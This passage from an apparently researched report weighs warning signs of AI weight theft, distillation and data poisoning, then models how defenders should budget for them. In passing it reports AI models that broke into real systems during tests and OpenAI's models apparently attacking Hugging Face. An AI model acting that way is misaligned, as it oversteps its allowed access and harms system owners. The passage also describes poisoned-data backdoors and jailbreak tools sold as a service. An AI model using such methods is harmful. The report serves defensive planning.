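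Attempts to approach laboratory staff could give the earliest warning of weight theft, because a state may spend years recruiting an insider before it needs one. In his model, Dean assumes that about 0.5% of staff with access to important secrets at the leading American company were leaking them to China at the end of 2024, roughly the rate of spies among key people on the Manhattan Project. He assumes this share rises to 1%, or 20 people out of 2,000, by the end of 2026.

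In January 2025, ten workshop participants gave a 51% chance that a group of 200 top researchers on a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government chose them to avoid this. If every researcher posed the same risk, that would mean about one compromised person in 280. A company can't observe how many of its staff are compromised, but it can count how often they report being approached by strangers. More reports may only mean that staff trust the company more, so it should also track how specific the requests are, since a question about server access is more worrying than a job offer.

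Falling returns from distillation would make theft more attractive, but those returns may not fall steadily. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in how OpenAI compresses long conversations that let them move a model's hidden reasoning to another model, which could make distillation cheaper. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) notes that developers may be able to stop direct campaigns but will find it harder to stop rivals from buying conversations from third parties. A single blocked campaign is therefore weak evidence of the shift. Slower improvement over several generations of rival models after such blocks would be stronger evidence, though chip shortages could also cause it.

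For mass criminals, the best sign is probably a research technique being sold as a tool that buyers can use without understanding it. Stolen login sessions and the iPhone exploit kit were both used more widely after they were packaged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already finds underground markets selling ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires. The NCSC considered it highly likely that skilled criminals would concentrate on getting around models' safeguards to sell AI-enabled tools "as a service". Neither shows that customers are buying adaptive jailbreaks or poisoned models. Because an advert shows only that someone is trying to sell a tool, repeat customers and independent tests are better evidence.

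### How far one sign should change a forecast

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a shift has begun. A particular sign would appear 60% of the time if it had, and 15% of the time if it hadn't. After seeing the sign, the analyst should update to:

(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 50%

The sign raises the analyst's estimate because it is four times as likely if the shift has begun as if it hasn't. If it were equally likely either way, the estimate would stay at 20%, however alarming the sign looked. Not seeing the sign would lower the estimate to about 11%.

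A second sign with the same ratio would raise the estimate from 50% to 80%, but only if it were independent of the first, which it often isn't. Better safeguards could raise both the price of jailbreaks and the bounties that developers offer, even if attackers' spending hadn't changed. If bounties rise 80% of the time with a shift and 60% without one when jailbreak prices have already risen, seeing both signs would raise the estimate only to 57%. An analyst who treated each news story about the same campaign as a separate sign would soon become far too confident.

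The 60% and 15% are guesses, and it is easy to choose them after seeing the sign. Writing them down beforehand, along with what would count as the sign, makes that harder.

### Dramatic incidents

One spectacular attack is weak evidence of a shift. Many groups attack AI systems and newspapers report the most remarkable attack, so a spectacular one is likely to be reported in most years anyway. If such an attack would appear in 90% of years after a shift and 70% of years before it, seeing one should raise the estimated probability that the shift has happened from 20% to only 24%.

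First reports can also misidentify the attacker. The attack on Hugging Face could easily have passed for a hostile operation until OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The incident was almost no evidence of what criminals or states had decided to spend. In the Metaculus question *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that the agents would be confirmed to have stolen any of OpenAI's weights.

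A dramatic incident is stronger evidence of a shift if it would almost never happen without one. An example would be a criminal gang caught with a working backdoor that it had planted in a leading model's pretraining data, because the gang would have had to wait months for an uncertain return. Even then, a lasting rise in sophisticated attacks would require other gangs to follow.

### Silent attacks

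A lack of reported thefts is also weak evidence that none has occurred, because a successful theft may never become public. In January 2025, ten workshop participants gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole a leading model's weights in 2027. If the government or the company announced half of the thefts it discovered, about 23% of thefts would become public fairly soon. An analyst who started with a 20% chance that a state had recently stolen a leading model should therefore lower it only to 16% after hearing of no theft.

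The same assumption makes Manifold's 41% chance of an announcement look odd. If only 23% of thefts become public, that figure implies that traders expected about two successful thefts from the four companies before 2027. More likely, they thought companies would detect and disclose most thefts, or the estimate was too high.

What the thief does with the weights affects the chance of discovery. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a developer could train a secret passphrase into its model and try it on any suspicious public service. A thief who sold access to the model would risk being caught this way, but an intelligence agency that ran the copy on its own computers wouldn't. The thefts most likely to be discovered are therefore the least typical of states.

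Poisoning can be even harder to detect. *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, an article from Compare the Cloud, summarises a warning from RUSI, a British defence think tank, that someone able to change a model's internals could permanently corrupt its behaviour without being detected. An attacker without that access can use poisoned data to plant a backdoor that is just as hard to detect. If a poisoned model had only a 5% chance of being discovered in a year, a year without a discovery would lower the estimated chance that a model is poisoned from 20% to only 19%.

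If somebody has searched for the poison and found nothing, the same 20% estimate would be lower. It would fall to 7% if the search had a 70% chance of finding poison that was there. The searcher can estimate that chance by planting harmless backdoors in test models and counting how many the search finds, although a real attacker may hide a backdoor better.

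## How should the prospect of a shift shape spending on defence?

A defender who doesn't know which attack will come next often does best to wait and see, because money spent on the wrong defence is wasted. Waiting works when the defender can undo the harm and put the missing defence in place quickly. It fails against the theft of model weights and the poisoning of training data, so defences against these need to be in place before anyone has seen an attack.

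### The case for waiting

The model that Böhme and Moore applied to card fraud quantifies the case for waiting. A defender owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible attacks, each of which requires a separate defence. In every round, the defender chooses which defences to pay for, and the attacker then uses the cheapest attack still open if it is profitable. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

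Suppose first that the defender knows what every attack costs. The cheapest costs *x*₁ and each one after it costs Δ*x* more, so attack number *i* costs *x*₁ + (*i* − 1)Δ*x*. The attacker gains a share *z* of an asset worth *a*, and will use any attack that costs no more than *za*. The number of attacks that meet this condition, rounded down, is the number of defences to buy:

*k*\* = ⌊(*za* − *x*₁ + Δ*x*) ÷ Δ*x*⌋

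An attack gains the attacker $25,000 (*za*). The cheapest attack costs $15,000 (*x*₁) and each one after it costs $1,000 more (Δ*x*), so the defender needs 11 defences. The attacker then gives up, because the twelfth attack would cost $26,000. Ten defences would be a waste of money, because the attacker would use the eleventh attack.

Real defenders know what their defences cost but can only guess what attacks cost. The table compares a defender who has one chance to buy defences with one who can add more after seeing an attack.

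| | No uncertainty | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chance: defences bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| One chance: rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| One chance: return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | None | None |
| Can react: defences bought at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Can react: rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Can react: return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

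Under moderate uncertainty, the defender with one chance buys a twelfth defence in case some attack is cheaper than it looks. Under high uncertainty, this defender buys nothing, because blocking enough attacks to be safe would cost more than it saved. The defender who can react starts with nine defences and lets the attacker show which others are needed. This defender faces more than twice as many attacks, but the returns in the table imply spending of about $15,400 a round, compared with $18,600 for the defender with one chance. After subtracting that spending, the defender who can react saves about $8,100 a round and the defender with one chance saves about $5,800.

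The number of defences needed also depends on what the attacker earns and what attacks cost. If the attacker earned only $20,000 from an attack that cost the defender $25,000, six defences would be enough. If AI instead made every attack $5,000 cheaper, the defender would need 16. At about $1,500 each, the average price implied by the first column, those 16 would cost $24,000 a round, almost as much as the loss they prevent.

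### When reacting works as well as planning

Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, without assuming that the attacker is rational. Their defender starts with no knowledge of the routes into a system and, after each attack, moves some of the budget to the route the attacker used. Over time, the attacker's average profit approaches what it would have been against the best fixed plan, drawn up by someone who knew every route in advance.

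If all routes are equally easy to defend, the attacker's extra profit per attack is at most:

*B*√(ln *E* ÷ 2*T*) + *B*(ln *E* + 1) ÷ *T*

Here *B* is the defence budget, *E* the number of routes and *T* the number of attacks so far. With 100 routes, the limit is about 5% of the budget after 1,000 attacks. After ten attacks it is 104%, which guarantees nothing because the defences can never cost the attacker more than 100% of the budget per attack. A company can learn from thousands of phishing emails, and an AI developer from thousands of attempted jailbreaks, but nobody will have a thousand thefts of the same model to learn from.

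Barth and colleagues state two conditions for their result: no single attack is catastrophic, and the defender can move money and staff between defences without a penalty. They also assume that the defender sees each attack.

### Where waiting fails

None of these conditions holds when attackers steal model weights. A developer can't recall copied weights the way it can replace a leaked password, and it may never learn that a state has them. The strongest protection also takes years to build, so a developer can't put it in place quickly after the first theft.

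Poisoned training data is a less extreme case. A developer that finds the poisoned data before training can discard it, but may have to retrain the model if it finds it afterwards. If customers have already built on the model, any backdoor the data created may survive in their versions too.

Outsiders also bear part of the loss. Böhme and Moore point out that their model counts only the defender's own costs. A laboratory that expects to lose $300 million in sales from a theft has no financial reason to spend $400 million preventing it, even if the thief could use the stolen AI model to do billions of dollars of damage to others.

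The longer a defence takes to build, the more a defender loses by waiting for the first attack before starting. Suppose a new kind of attack will begin in three years, then happen about twice a year and cost $100,000 each time. The defence costs $50,000 a year to run, so a defender who waits for the first attack saves about three and a half years of running costs, or $175,000. If the defence takes a month to set up, waiting leads to about $117,000 in losses and is the better choice. If it takes three years, the defender suffers about seven attacks and loses about $700,000, which is more than waiting saved.

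The table applies both tests to the main defences. The times are rough judgements.

| Defence | Can the defender undo the harm? | Time to put in place | When to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger logins, software updates, limits on API keys | Usually | Days to months | Now, because attackers already use these routes |
| A filter against a new jailbreak | Partly, since nobody can take back a harmful answer | Days to weeks | After the attack, with a team ready |
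| Records and checks of training data | Only by retraining | Weeks, but before training starts | Now |
| Limits on data leaving the servers that hold weights | No | Months | Now |
| Vetting and protecting staff with access to weights | No | Months to years | Now |
| A data centre built to resist states | No | Years | Start now, or pay to be able to start quickly |

The last row is a compromise between building and waiting. Suppose a secure facility costs $300 million and there is a 40% chance that the laboratory will need it. For $30 million, the laboratory could prepare the design and reserve the site and equipment, then build quickly if a warning sign appeared. The expected cost is $150 million ($30 million plus 40% of $300 million), half the cost of building immediately.

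That assumes the laboratory sees the sign in time. If missing it would lead to a $1 billion theft, the compromise is cheaper only when the chance of missing it is below 37.5%. That is hard to achieve for theft by a state, because even a completed theft may go unnoticed and the preparations are arguably harder to spot. A laboratory with a model that states want should therefore probably start building defences now. Böhme and Moore also found that when defences need large upfront investments, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them early.

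### Prevention or faster repair

A defender can also choose between spending on finding flaws before attackers do and spending on repairing damage faster once they get in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* treats these as separate investments in a Stackelberg game, where one player commits first and the other responds. In the model, the attacker gives up once the rate of finding flaws multiplied by the rate of repair reaches a threshold.

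In the paper's numerical experiments, which use illustrative units, the best mix of spending on finding flaws and on faster repair depended on how cheap attacks were. When attacks were very cheap, the best policy spent nothing extra on finding flaws and made repair 2.4 times as fast. Compared with a defender who could pay only for finding flaws, one who could pay for both had a lower total cost, including losses (4.10 rather than 6.57), and a shorter expected time under attackers' control (0.30 rather than 0.79). When attacks cost twice as much, it was best to spend on both. Attackers still got in 58% of the time, the same as when the defender paid only for finding flaws, but the expected time under their control was less than half as long. Deterring attackers completely became worthwhile only when attacks cost almost five times as much as in the cheapest case.

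AI is expected to make attacks cheaper, which is a reason to spend more on repair. If AI halves the cost of searching for flaws, the threshold doubles. To keep up, a defender who can improve both finding and repair has to make each about 41% faster, while one who can improve only finding has to make it twice as fast.

But the paper measures harm by how long an attacker stays in control. That suits a hijacked AI assistant, which does more damage the longer it runs, but a thief who has copied the weights doesn't need to stay. If the attacker gets the whole prize, *V*, on getting in, the same reasoning gives a condition on prevention alone:

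*m* ≥ *Vr* ÷ *c*

Here *m* is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, *r* is how productive the attacker's search is, and *c* is what that search costs. The condition no longer depends on repair, and halving *c* doubles the prevention required.

Limiting outgoing traffic makes fast response useful again. If the limit means that copying a three-terabyte file takes almost three days, a team that notices the theft within an hour can cut the connection before the thief has 2% of the file. Without the limit, the thief could use the data centre's full connection and finish within that hour.

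Some repairs also block many more jailbreaks than others. Suppose 1,000 jailbreaks exploit ten underlying weaknesses, 100 each, and every test finds one of the 1,000 at random. Blocking all 1,000 one at a time would take about 7,500 tests on average, but fixing the underlying weakness each time would block them all in about 29. Both figures assume that later updates don't undo earlier repairs. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so developers should rerun old attacks after every update.

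### What other defenders spend

A company's safety also depends on how easily criminals can make money from everyone else. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, simulated 50 ransomware gangs and 5,000 companies, using industry data on ransoms, recovery costs and security budgets. In each round, each company chose security, insurance or neither, based on what looked best for itself. In all 100 runs, the companies eventually lost everything.

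In the simulation, most companies at first bought neither security nor insurance, so their security decayed. The gangs took ransoms from the weakest companies until they could afford to attack the strongest. Hastings and Sethumadhavan then required every company to spend a minimum share of its resources on security. With a 1% minimum, roughly what real companies spend, the companies still lost everything, mostly to security costs. With a 2% minimum, their average chance of stopping an attack passed 70% within about ten rounds, before the gangs had grown rich. Attacks stopped, and the companies spent less on security overall than they had under the 1% rule. Requiring more than 2% mostly wasted money, and compulsory insurance made almost no difference.

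The 2% figure isn't a reliable target for real companies, because in most of the simulations companies could lose wealth but never earn any. When wealth could grow by 1% or more per round, companies outgrew their losses even though their security fell to nothing. The idea that easy victims finance attacks on harder ones is more believable, since cheap attacks are an obvious way to raise the money that a costly one requires in advance.

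However, a minimum standard takes away the profit that keeps criminals using cheap attacks. As AI lowers the cost of preparation, it could therefore reduce the total number of attacks but make a larger share of them sophisticated. The standard would still be worth having, but the most attractive targets would need protection well beyond it.

### Anthropic's choices in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models, running without cyber safeguards during tests, had got into real computer systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, responded to these incidents and a similar one at UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company planned changes to containment and monitoring, and lent 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. At $350,000 a year each,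 about a junior researcher's pay, they would cost roughly $52 million a year. Moving them within weeks is the kind of flexibility that Barth and colleagues assume.

In November, before any known theft, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, partly to improve the security of model weights (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. He may extend it if security and safety haven't improved enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

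This is the right order for a loss that nobody can reverse, because the protection comes before there is anything to steal. In six weeks, though, a company can remove unnecessary access and tighten its monitoring, but it can't build a new kind of data centre. Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in its share offering (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At the upper end of RAND's scale, engineering and construction take the longest.

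The delay gives the rest of the world very little extra time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay's value for security therefore depends on what Anthropic gets done in the six weeks.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Withholding a model makes its weights more attractive to steal, so a company that holds back its best model should spend more on preventing theft at the same time.

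A laboratory that delays on its own also risks falling behind. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), but one day's share price is weak evidence. Amodei has also proposed a law that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless security had improved to match. Such a law would hold competitors to the same limits, and could make laboratories take more account of the harm a theft would do to outsiders.

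### Budgets for two defenders

Suppose a company rents a language model and connects it to its email and files. Without any protection, it expects attacks through its AI systems to cost it $600,000 a year. In 2002, Gordon and Loeb found that, for two plausible relationships between spending and risk, a defender should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss, which would be about $221,000 for this company.

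They left open whether this ceiling applied generally, and it doesn't. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives an example within their assumptions where the best level of investment is close to 50%. Loosening a technical condition gives another where it is close to 100%. In both, a large enough investment removes almost all of the risk. The 37% is therefore only a rough guide, but it makes $200,000 a reasonable budget for this company. The split below is invented.

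| Measure | Yearly cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger logins, software updates, spending limits on API keys, and few permissions for AI agents | $130,000 | Now |
| Activity logs, and a rehearsed way to shut off an agent or cancel a key | $40,000 | Now |
| A contract that gives quick access to specialists who search for hidden intruders | $20,000 | When more break-ins in its industry start without a leaked password or known flaw |
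| A contract for testing downloaded models for backdoors | $10,000 | When criminals start selling backdoored models that work |

The company spends 85% of its budget on attacks that are already common and on limiting their damage. It spends nothing on protecting model weights because it has none. It leaves jailbreaks of the rented model mostly to the provider, which can fix them for every customer. The two contracts cost little because the company pays for the full service only if it needs it. If it began training a model on its own data, it would need to check that data before the first training run, without waiting for a sign of a shift.

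A frontier laboratory has to protect something that states may already want. Suppose it spends $400 million a year on security.

| Measure | Yearly cost | When to start, and what should trigger more |
|---|---|---|
| The company's basic measures, across all staff and suppliers | $80 million | Now |
| Limits on outgoing data, and on who and what can reach the weights | $120 million | Now; more before training a much stronger model |
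| Vetting staff, and helping them report suspicious approaches | $30 million | Now; more when strangers ask staff specific questions about servers or access |
| Records of training data, searches for poison, and clean copies to retrain from | $20 million | Now; a fresh search when new owners of expired domains replace files in a dataset |
| Finding and fixing jailbreaks | $50 million | Now; more when working jailbreaks sell for thousands of dollars |
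| First stage of a facility built to resist states | $100 million | Now; faster if rivals gain less from distillation over several generations of models |
| The ability to delay training or release | Nothing until used | When a model's abilities outgrow the protection around it |

The laboratory spends $250 million, more than 60% of its budget, on preventing theft, even though no state is publicly known to have stolen a leading model's weights. That would be excessive if the laboratory could recover from a theft, but the first one may do permanent damage, and the laboratory may not discover it in time to respond.

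Delaying training is the quickest of these measures to use. It could reduce the risk until a slower defence is ready, but only if the laboratory has already begun to build that defence. The laboratory should also decide in advance who can order a delay and which security tests the new model's systems must pass, because both will be harder to agree on once the chips are ready and competitors are about to release their own models.
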